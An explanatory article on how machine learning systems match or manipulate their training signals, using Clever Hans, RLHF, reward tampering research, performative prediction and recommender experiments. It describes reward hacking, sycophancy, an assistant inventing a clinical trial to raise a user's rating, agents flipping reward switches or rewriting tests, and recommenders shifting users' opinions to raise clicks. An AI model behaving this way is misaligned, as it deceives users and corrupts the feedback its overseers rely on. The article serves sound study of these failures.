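# Signal matching and signal manipulation in machine learning

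## What it means to match a signal or to manipulate it

Designers of a machine learning system can seldom directly measure what they want. They train the system against a stand-in, such as labels on images, ratings from users or marks from an automatic grader, and training reinforces whatever scores well. A system that scores well may have learned what its designers meant, or it may have learned to rely on something else in its inputs that usually accompanies it. Both are signal matching, which means fitting the score as given. The system may also have raised its score by changing the person or program that produces it, which is signal manipulation.

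A horse named Hans is the classic case of a good score with the wrong explanation. In Berlin in 1904, his owner, an old mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, was showing visitors that Hans could apparently read, count and do sums, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse on each kind of problem, both with a questioner who knew the answer and with nobody present who knew it. On number cards, Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 tests when he did not. For sums, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number in the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the two men repeated the tests knowing the totals, he got 29 of 31. Over all the series, Hans was right 90 to 100% of the time with a knowing questioner and at most 10% of the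 time without one. Pfungst attributed the low scores to chance.

Hans also had to see the questioner. With large blinders on, he answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Earlier tests, with smaller blinders that von Osten had offered, nearly led to the opposite conclusion. In 39 of those 108 tests, it was unclear whether Hans had peered over the edge, and he answered 72% of the 39 correctly. Von Osten counted these as tests in which Hans could not see the questioner, so the horse seemed to need no visual sign at all.

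After setting a problem, the questioner bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Von Osten did not know he was making these movements. Pfungst then made them on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20 times. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and didn't raise his head until 14, Hans tapped 14 times.

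Pfungst's account of how the horse learned this is partly conjecture but persuasive. Von Osten gave a carrot for each right answer. The wooden pins, counting balls and spoken words meant nothing to a horse, and the only constant before each carrot was the final jerk of von Osten's body. The carrots therefore reinforced stopping at the jerk, although von Osten believed he was rewarding arithmetic.

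### Four terms, three cases, three questions

The *intended signal* is the property that designers want a system to track or produce, such as disease in a scan, correctness in an answer, or, for von Osten, the number on the card. The *recorded signal* is the label, rating or score that training uses in its place, which for Hans was the carrot. The *source* is whatever produces the recorded signal. For Hans it was von Osten, and elsewhere it may be a dataset, an automatic grader, or a model that predicts human ratings. A *proxy* is a feature that correlates with the intended signal in training but can stop correlating with it later, as the head jerk did when Pfungst timed it to fall on the wrong tap.

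Nothing in the data marks a feature as intended. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of a classifier that has to sort photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear against water, so a classifier can score well by looking at the background. If the designers want the kind of bird, the background is the proxy. If they wanted the habitat, the background would be the intended feature and the plumage the proxy, with not one photograph changed. (The survey also has Hans reading faces. Pfungst found that a questioner could turn his back and still get answers, because the cue was in the head movement.)

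A system is matching a signal when it fits what the source provides without changing the source, whether it tracks the intended signal or relies on a proxy. In signal manipulation, the system raises its score by changing what the source believes, wants, can see or records.

Ordinary testing does not separate these cases, even the two kinds of matching. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions. A rule about shape would also have worked on the original pictures, and so would a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.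 All three rules get the same score when the test pictures are generated in the same way as the training pictures.

Telling the cases apart takes an intervention, and three questions say which one to make:

1. Does the output follow when only the intended feature changes?
2. Does the output follow when only the proxy changes?
3. Does the high score survive when the source is frozen, so that outputs cannot alter it?

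Freezing the source means holding its beliefs, wishes, view of the situation and records as they were before the system acted, and then asking what score it would give. This can be done literally with a computer program, but with a person it often has to be approximated, for example by asking for a judgement from somebody the system has had no chance to influence.

| | Follows the intended feature alone? | Follows the proxy alone? | Score survives a frozen source? |
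|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking the intended signal | Yes | No | Yes, unless a true answer had to change the source's mind |
| Relying on a proxy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulating the source | Not reliably | Not reliably | No, or it drops |

Pfungst in effect ran the first two tests on Hans. When Hans was shown new cards whose numbers the questioner did not know, he got 8% right, so his taps did not follow the number. When the number stayed at 13 but the questioner's head jerk was delayed, Hans tapped 20 times, so his taps did follow the jerk. Nobody held von Osten's behavior fixed, but the account of the training makes the answer fairly clear. Von Osten leaned and straightened because he was watching the hoof, and Hans earned carrots by fitting his taps to that habit.

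Hans the horse did affect his master, von Osten. Pfungst thought that von Osten grew less tense as Hans's successes mounted, and that his movements shrank as a result. Pfungst also saw the movements grow coarser again when Hans needed retraining after the blinder tests. But influence on a source is manipulation only where it raises the score, and fainter cues made carrots harder for Hans to earn, so he was relying on a proxy, not manipulating his master.

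Real systems are less clear-cut than the cases in the table. A classifier can use both the bird and the water, so changing either one shifts its output partway. The useful measurement is how far the output or the score moves under each change.

### How training supplies the score

In *supervised learning*, developers collect inputs with labels attached, and a training algorithm adjusts the system until its outputs agree with the labels. The labels are fixed before training starts and the system's outputs can't change them during the run, so whatever it learns there is matching. Many proxies can still fit the labels. *Navigating Shortcuts* points out that a bird classifier receives images and labels but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. Manipulation becomes possible only if the system's outputs influence new labels that people gather later.

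*Reinforcement learning* does not use labelled answers. The system is called a *policy* in this setting because it is a rule for turning a situation or prompt into an output. It acts and receives a number, the reward, and training makes actions that brought high reward more likely. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides the source of the reward into an implemented reward function, usually a computer program; a mechanism that collects information for it; and sometimes a way for a user to update it. If the policy acts in the same world that contains these parts, its actions may affect them. A system trained on a file of labels cannot affect the labels in this way, which is why most worries about manipulation concern reinforcement learning.

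*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, combines the two. Companies use it to turn a language model that merely continues text into an assistant. The overview *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out the usual order of work:

- Developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further, by supervised learning, on demonstrations of good answers.
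- People then compare answers. An annotator sees a prompt with two candidate answers and picks the better one. From many such choices developers train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a number, so that a wider gap between two numbers stands for a more confident prediction that people would prefer the higher one.
- The assistant, now the policy, writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards answers with high scores. A penalty keeps it from straying too far from the model it started as.

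In RLHF, human annotators are the source for the reward model, and the reward model is the source for the policy. Anyone judging whether a signal is matched or manipulated in RLHF therefore has to specify which source they mean.

Whether a policy can influence its annotators also depends on when they make their comparisons. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, where developers have only a fixed set of comparisons, from online RLHF, where they collect more during training. In offline RLHF, the annotators finish before the policy starts to optimise, so its outputs cannot influence them. In online RLHF, people read the policy's new answers and their choices train the next reward model, so the policy's outputs can affect its later scores by influencing those people. User ratings of a finished product allow the same influence if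 the developers train on them.

Developers can also change the source of the signal. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe one variant in which another AI model compares the outputs and one in which a program, such as a unit test or a mathematics checker, scores them. They argue that all of these methods reduce a complicated human aim to a much simpler score, so very different outputs, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can score the same. How much harm this does depends on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how strongly training or selection favours high-scoring outputs. On their account, high scores go with real quality early in training, but strong pressure later pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data. The score for these outputs can depend on surface features, such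 as an authoritative tone.

### An assistant and a user who is wrong

Suppose a user tells an assistant that she has a cold and that antibiotics will clear it up, then asks whether she should take some she has left over. Her belief is false, because colds are viral and antibiotics do nothing for them. She will rate the answer, and developers will train on the rating. The intended signal is a correct answer, but the recorded signal is her rating, and she is its source.

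One assistant tells her that the pills will not help. If it says this because of the facts of the illness, it is tracking the intended signal, and it may get a poor rating as a result.

Another assistant tells the user to go ahead, because people tend to rate agreement highly and training has made it agree. This is *sycophancy*, which means endorsing what a user believes or wants to hear when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else. It is also simply proxy use, because the answer flatters the user's existing bias towards her own opinion and leaves that bias unchanged. Her rating would still be high if her beliefs were held fixed as they were before she read the answer.

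For an example of manipulation, suppose instead that the user half doubts that antibiotics are a good idea for her cold, because a doctor once warned her against them. She would give plain agreement a middling mark. The assistant tells her to go ahead and adds that a large clinical trial found that antibiotics halve the length of a cold. No such trial exists, but she believes the claim, drops her doubt and gives full marks. If she had kept her doubt, the same answer would have earned only the middling mark. The difference between the two marks is what the assistant gained by giving her a false belief.

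We can answer the other two questions by changing one part of this example at a time. First, we change only the intended feature, which is the illness. The user still thinks she needs antibiotics, but she now has a bacterial throat infection for which they do work. An assistant that tracks the facts changes its answer, while one that echoes her opinion says yes both times. Next, we return to the cold and change only the proxy, which is her opinion. She now writes that antibiotics are useless for a cold, and the assistant that echoes her tells her not to take them. That answer is correct even though the assistant is still echoing her, so we shouldn't judge a system by a single conversation.

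### Why the border is hard to draw

Taken literally, "raising the score by changing what the source believes" would include good teaching, because an honest correction also changes what the source believes. If an assistant explains why antibiotics don't work against viruses, the user may be convinced and rate the answer highly. She would not have given that rating if her beliefs had stayed the same.

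Everitt and colleagues addressed a similar problem with reward functions that users are meant to update, and their answer applies well here. Designers rely on certain conditions, such as the system leaving the feedback alone, to keep the implemented reward in line with the intended one. Influence becomes tampering when it makes one of those conditions fail. The designers of an assistant rely on users learning true things from its answers, not false ones. So freezing the source identifies the scores that depend on a change in someone's mind, but we have to ask about the intended feature to determine whether that change was teaching or deception.

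A harder problem is that people can be consistently misled by the same things. Suppose most raters trust any answer that cites a clinical trial. We could say that a policy that invents trials exploits a fixed bias, with citations as the proxy, much as the sycophantic assistant exploits raters' liking for agreement. We could also say that it plants false beliefs. Both descriptions are accurate. The invented trial is a proxy if we treat the rater's disposition to believe citations as fixed, and manipulation if we instead treat her beliefs about antibiotics as fixed.

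Freezing beliefs seems the better convention, because flattery and deception have different consequences. Flattery leaves a rater's opinions unchanged, but deception gives her a new false belief that can lead her to score other wrong answers higher in later conversations.

RLHF has two sources of signal, so the same behaviour can match the reward model while manipulating the user. For example, annotators comparing answers might be deceived by ones that cite invented trials, and a reward model trained on their choices would then score such answers highly. Suppose developers train a policy against this reward model and never update it. Because the reward model stays frozen, the policy keeps its high score and is matching its source, through a proxy. But the policy has learned to give answers that deceive people, and these would also deceive a user who reads and rates them, which makes the behaviour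 manipulation with respect to her.

The definition of manipulation does not require the system to intend anything, and none of the three questions is about intent. Strong descriptions still call for some caution. Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule from animal psychology for machine learning: a system should not be credited with a high-level ability when shortcut learning explains the result well enough. An invented trial in one answer may just be a turn of phrase that raters once liked. Showing manipulation requires evidence that the score depended on a change in the source, and a false sentence in the output is not enough by itself.

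### The names already in use

Researchers discuss signal matching and signal manipulation under several older names rather than as a standard pair of terms. Most of those names distinguish failures by something other than how the system got its score.

*Shortcut learning* falls almost entirely under matching. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on ordinary tests but fails under changed conditions, so a model that uses one is relying on a proxy. "Spurious correlation" and "Clever Hans behaviour" mean roughly the same thing. So does "confounder" in much machine learning writing, although *Navigating Shortcuts* recommends keeping that word for its older meaning in the study of causes, a common cause of two things that makes them correlate. Geirhos and colleagues extend the idea to reinforcement learning with the example of a program that learned to pause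 Tetris forever to avoid losing. This is also matching, because the scoring rules did not change.

*Reward hacking* is the broadest term and covers both matching a signal and manipulating it. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, first defined it formally as poor performance on the true reward caused by optimising an imperfect stand-in for it. This definition depends on the outcome, not on how the policy reached it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that collects its reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. A drone that rewrote its own score would also fit the definition. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term for separate mechanisms, including exploiting a learned reward, exploiting the visible test cases and manipulating the environment in which a program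 runs.

The word "proxy" has more than one meaning in this literature. Skalse and his co-authors use it for the whole imperfect reward function, which is the recorded signal, while writers on shortcuts usually mean a single feature. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also uses it for a reward function, but requires that function to correlate with the true reward under some ordinary base policy. In its traffic-control example, average speed tracks commuting time well when people drive normally, but a policy that optimises speed can still leave commuters worse off than typical human driving does.

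*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking in a way that is close to the distinction between matching and manipulation, but not the same. It separates flaws in the reward from flaws in the learning environment, such as bugs that let an agent bypass the challenge, and calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and environments together define a task. Exploiting a glitch in a simulated world may leave the scorer untouched, so the second category includes many cases of matching.

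Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels by what the policy exploits: surface features of the output, including length and sycophancy; shortcuts in the reasoning behind it; the evaluator; and the environment, including test files and logs. Exploiting surface features or reasoning shortcuts is matching, and rewriting tests is manipulation. The evaluator level covers both manipulation of the judge and exploitation of its existing blind spots, which is matching because those blind spots are fixed biases.

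*Specification gaming* is often a synonym for reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes the two by timing. It defines reward hacking as something a model learns in training and specification gaming as exploiting a flawed task description once the model is in use, and it counts sycophancy as specification gaming. This distinction is independent of the one between matching and manipulation, which depends on how a failure earned its score rather than when it happened.

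The nearest existing term to signal manipulation is *reward tampering*. Everitt and colleagues use it only for inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, and explicitly exclude gaming a reward function. They divide it into tampering with the reward function and tampering with the information that reaches it, and analyse both with causal diagrams. The first kind includes *feedback tampering*, which is influence on how people train or update the reward function. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes this more simply as influencing the users who train a learned reward model. The invented clinical trial is an example of feedback tampering whenever the user's rating is used in training. Everitt and colleagues mention a possible present-day case of reward tampering, the hypothesis that social media algorithms alter their users' emotional state to get more "likes".

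Another part of the field uses "manipulation" to mean people gaming a model. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) is about people who change their own behaviour because a model is judging them, as an applicant might after learning what a scoring system rewards. In signal manipulation, by contrast, the model's outputs change the person or program that scores it.

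## Mapping how a system could influence its own signal

Developers can look for routes to manipulation before they train a system. They list what the system's output can affect, draw an arrow wherever one thing affects another, and follow the arrows from the output to the recorded score. If a route passes through the source's beliefs, wishes, view or records, the system could in principle raise its score by changing them.

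Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, map how a system could influence its own signal using a *causal influence diagram*. A square is a decision the system makes, a diamond is the score it maximises, and a circle is anything else that matters. An arrow into a square shows what the system knows when it decides. Every other arrow means one thing can affect another. The arrows may not form a loop, so anything that changes over time needs a circle for each stage. For example, a user's opinions before and after she reads a feed get separate circles.

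One example is a recommender that picks posts for a user and gets its reward from her clicks. It starts with an estimate of her original opinions. Its posts affect her clicks directly, since people click on what interests them. The posts also affect her later opinions, which affect her clicks.

| Route from output to score | Do the designers want the system to use it? |
|---|---|
| Posts → clicks | Yes. Posts that suit the user as she is earn more clicks. |
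| Posts → user's later opinions → clicks | No. Posts could earn clicks by making her easier to please or to predict. |

Designers have to fill in the right-hand column because the arrows alone don't determine it. They can do this only if they have thought about what the clicks were supposed to measure.

### When a route creates an incentive

Suppose a user clicks on half of the political stories she sees, and a month of heavy exposure to politics would raise this to 90%. Suppose also that she clicks on half of all other stories, whatever the feed has shown her. In the long run, a recommender rewarded for clicks does best by showing her politics until her taste changes.

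To see how much of the score comes through her opinions, we keep the stories the same and change only the opinions. With the opinions that the heavy feed produced, she clicks on 90% of the political stories. With the opinions that a mixed feed would have left her with, she clicks on 50% of the same stories. So the recommender has what *Agent Incentives* calls an *instrumental control incentive* on her opinions. The formal condition is that, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

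$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa]$$

Here $U$ is the score and $pa$ is the information available at the decision. $U_{X_d}$ is the score when the variable $X$ takes the value that some decision $d$ would have given it, while everything else goes as it does under $\pi^*$. In the example, $X$ is her later opinions and $d$ is the mixed feed. For each political story, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.9.

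Developers seldom have numbers like these before training, but *Agent Incentives* also proves a criterion that requires only the diagram's arrows. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to the score. The user's later opinions lie on such a path. The recommender would score higher if she had always loved politics, but her original opinions are not on such a path because no post can change what she thought before she read it. An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), excludes such variables because incentives are supposed to predict what an agent will do, so they should cover only what it can influence.

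The criterion also leaves out side effects. If the heavy feed makes the user anxious but her anxiety doesn't affect her clicks, the recommender has no incentive to make her anxious, though it may still do so.

Developers can remove an incentive by removing the causal path that creates it. *Agent Incentives* suggests rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, so that changing her opinions no longer increases the reward. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on. If developers fit the model to her clicks after a month of political stories, the reward would again depend on her changed opinions. One way to avoid this is to train the model to predict clicks on each post as if the platform had offered only that post.

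### Tampering with the reward itself

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues apply the same kind of diagram to the process that computes a reward. Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and the user wants diamonds. Two switches on the grid set the reward for each diamond and each rock to either +1 or −1. Both switches are initially set wrong, with rocks at +1 and diamonds at −1. The user corrects both switches if the agent passes by, and the agent can flip a switch by stepping on it.

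With the switches set correctly, delivering one diamond and no rocks earns 1 point per time step. If the agent sets both switches to +1 and also delivers a rock, it earns 2 points per time step. An optimal reinforcement learner therefore sets the switches this way and collects everything. The diagram shows in advance that this is possible, because it has a path from the agent's action through the switches to the reward, as well as the intended path through the position of the diamonds.

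In another version, the switches stay as they are, but the agent can tape pictures of diamonds over its own camera. The reward program then works correctly on false information. Both versions count as signal manipulation, since the agent changes either what the source rewards or the information the source receives.

Diagrams are most useful when a design looks safe. Suppose the agent judges all its future plans by the switch settings at the moment it plans, so that flipping a switch seems pointless. It can still have a reason to influence the switches if it takes into account that later settings will change how it behaves. The diagram then contains a path from its current action to the later settings, then to its later actions, and finally to the number of rocks that reach the goal. While the switches are still wrong, its best plan is to avoid the user and go on collecting rocks. If it plans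 as though the settings will never change, that path disappears. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and ends up gathering diamonds.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) argue in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that a recommender that changes its users' opinions is not tampering with its reward. The rule that a click is worth one point stays intact, and the user is part of the environment that the rule scores, so they call this *user tampering* and class it as tampering with how the environment behaves. The distinction matters for remedies because several fixes for reward tampering assume that the user's true wishes don't affect what happens next, but a recommender learns only because users' interests affect their clicks. They also see a problem with rewarding predicted clicks, since a recommender tied to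 an old model of a user will keep showing her very little political content even if she becomes interested in politics of her own accord.

The classification does not matter when deciding whether a system manipulates its signal. The recorded signal is the user's clicks, so she is its source, and changing what she wants raises the score.

### Predictions that change the data

A recommender affects people by choosing what they see, but a system that only makes predictions can also affect its data if people act on what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that estimates a high risk of default for a loan applicant and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions *performative*.

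The usual theory of supervised learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution that results when people act on a model with parameters $\theta$. If $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a case $Z$, its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

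A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

It is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data that it has itself produced:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

The formulas differ only in the distribution under the expectation. The test for stability compares models on the same fixed data, while the test for optimality evaluates each model on the data it would have caused. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes stability as good prediction in hindsight and optimality as a counterfactual comparison. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that, in general, neither property implies the other.

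Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, but the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $\mu$ is the coin's own bias and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the prediction's influence on it. With squared error as the loss, the performative risk works out as

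$$PR(\theta) = \tfrac14 - 2\mu\theta + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\theta^2$$

which is lowest at $\theta_{PO} = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. For stability, we hold the data at those that $\theta$ produced. The best reply is then $\mu + \varepsilon\theta$, and this equals $\theta$ itself only at $\theta_{PS} = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$.

When $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2 and $X$ is +1, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83.3%, but heads comes up 76.7% of the time. It overestimates the frequency by almost seven percentage points, yet its average squared error is lower, at 0.183 against 0.188. This is because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

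This example shows that developers give credit for steering when they compare models by how each performs on the data it causes, but not when they only refit a model to the latest data. In the coin example, a developer who starts at $\theta = 0.2$ and keeps retraining gets 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable value of 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way when the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to any learning algorithm whose average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, and names recommender systems as a setting where such retraining naturally arises.

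That is only partly reassuring, because a stable model may still have changed its data a great deal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that shape outcomes while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from those outcomes. A predictor with a good record of accuracy may therefore have caused the outcomes it predicted.

### Ninety per cent accurate about a different person

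Such a record can be misleading, as the example of the user who likes politics half the time shows. Suppose the platform now scores a model by how often it correctly predicts whether she will click on a political story, and the model must make the same prediction for every story. At first she clicks on half, so either prediction is right 50% of the time. After a month of heavy exposure she clicks on 90%, and a model that always predicts a click is right 90% of the time.

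The whole gain of 40 points comes from the change in the user. On her clicks from before the exposure, the same guess is still only 50% accurate, so the model has learned nothing more about the user as she was before. Testing on new clicks would not reveal this, because she makes them after she has changed. To detect this, the developers need her earlier clicks, or clicks from similar users whose feeds the system does not control.

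The definitions from *Performative Prediction* apply directly. The error rate is 10% with the heavy feed and 50% with a mixed feed that leaves her tastes alone, so minimising performative risk favours the heavy feed. But retraining on the data from one feed gives no reason to switch to the other, because "click" is a best guess under both, even with the mixed feed, where no guess has an error rate below 50%.

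Accuracy can also rise because unpredictable users leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Imagine 100 users, of whom 50 click on every political story and 50 click on half. A model that always predicts a click is right 75% of the time. If the feed annoys the less predictable 50 until they leave, the same prediction is right every time.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean any change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. The term applies both when users change and when they leave. The authors stress that such shifts can be good. For example, a collision alarm that works well makes its own predictions false because drivers brake in response. They are concerned about learners that benefit from a shift the designers did not intend.

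### What brought the incentive out in behaviour

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three easily confused properties of incentives. An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would show that behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner actually does so. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

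"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" describes two tests simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses all its variation at the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. The learner fails the test if it accepts a worse score now to get an easier task later.

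The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns the agent half a point more in the current round but loses it a full point in the next. The designers set the agent to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should always defect. An agent that cooperates is giving up points now to improve its own future circumstances, which is the behaviour the test is meant to detect.

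Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests, almost never showing the hidden incentive. The researchers then added an outer layer of training without changing the loss or the reward. In this layer, called *population-based training*, many learners run side by side, and the algorithm periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed the tests. Each learner was still short-sighted, but those whose past behaviour had improved their own situation scored well at selection time, so the algorithm copied them.

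Selection over a longer period was only part of the explanation, because failures occurred even when the algorithm chose survivors after every step. Krueger and colleagues therefore ran two controls. To isolate the effect of the longer period, they replaced population-based training with another outer learner, which adjusted the agent to raise its total reward over an interval. Cooperation then appeared only if the interval was longer than one step.

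The other control had no outer layer. It used *Q-learning*, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, and the agent again counted only immediate reward. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. An agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated last time, so its cooperative moves tend to coincide with good rewards. Q-learning attributes those rewards to the current move, so the agent can learn to cooperate without foresight.

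Rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from its own earlier actions, reduced failures in both tests to near the ordinary level. Some small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. This supports the causal account, since breaking the link between a learner and the consequences of its actions mostly removed the behaviour.

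### Recommenders in simulation

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing a user an article always increased her interest in its topic, and users came back more or less often depending on how much they liked the top article. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also shifted both the users' interests and the mix of users faster. At the same level of accuracy, it caused more shift than ordinary training when recommenders were more than 60% accurate, and less when they were below that. Rotation did not work well here. The researchers had built the shift into the simulation, so their finding is that changing the training method increased it.

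Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to one user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. Each user has a fixed chance of clicking on each source, except that seeing content from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on their own side's content. They took this effect from research on social media but greatly simplified it. They trained a Q-learning agent, this time one that counted future rewards, on five users ranging from strongly left to strongly right.

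With a left-wing user, the agent spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning her preferences. In the second quarter it mostly showed her right-wing content, which she seldom clicked on. For the second half it switched to left-wing content, which she now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist user, whom it could not polarise, the content he liked. The agent used the same strategy with users it had not encountered in training.

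The second phase reduces reward at the time, so it is hard to explain except by its effect on later clicks. Yet a crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with whichever source had done best, got a similar total reward. An agent may therefore settle on manipulation even where a harmless policy would do almost as well.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) comes close to measuring the score with a frozen source. It simulates users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect the feed to offer. Users with certain tastes choose less randomly, which makes engagement easier to earn, so a recommender can gain by shifting users towards those tastes. The paper scores the items that users chose in three ways: by their tastes at the time, by their tastes at the start, and by the tastes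 they would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender, which used reinforcement learning, had the highest engagement by the ordinary measure, but users' choices under it had slightly negative value when judged by their starting tastes. The short-sighted recommender had no incentive to change users' tastes for later gain, but it still shifted them in the same direction, though less far. So a recommender can influence users even when short-sighted training removes the incentive to do so.

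Training rewarded the penalised recommenders for doing well on the measures in the last two columns, so their improvement there is unsurprising. The long-term one improved while losing only about two points of ordinary engagement, which is the more informative result.

These experiments also address a weakness of diagrams, which show that a path exists but not how strong it is. Carroll and colleagues trained a model of users on logs of what earlier recommenders had shown them and what they had chosen, then used it to predict how their tastes would change under a new recommender. On the sum of the three measures, the model estimated 8.91 for the unpenalised long-term recommender and 14.87 for the penalised one, against true values of 6.33 and 16.05. The estimate was too high for the manipulative recommender, but the model ranked the two correctly without either being deployed to real users.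 Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, and that real tastes may change in more complicated ways.

### Recommenders in the field

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Since then, field experiments with real users have tested individual arrows in the diagram.

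The best evidence on how posts affect opinions comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. Users who switched became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The switch had no detectable effect on partisanship.

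Nature Asia's summary of the study, which had 4,965 participants, reports that users who left the algorithmic feed hardly changed their views or the accounts they followed. This may explain why earlier experiments with Meta that switched the algorithm off found little effect. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that those experiments could not determine whether early exposure had already shaped people's views.

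The X experiment shows that a real feed can change opinions while raising engagement, but not that the change in opinions caused the rise in engagement. The algorithm showed more posts by activists and fewer from traditional news outlets, and users may have clicked more on such posts without changing their minds. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show the same posts to people whose opinions the feed had not yet affected.

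*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), also a large randomised field experiment, provides evidence on what happens after users change. A platform ran a temporary content moderation campaign for the public good. Users behaved differently during the campaign, the recommender learned from that behaviour and reallocated their feeds, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. The temporary change in behaviour therefore had a lasting effect on what the recommender showed users. But the campaign caused the initial change, so this isn't a case of a recommender altering users for its own reward.

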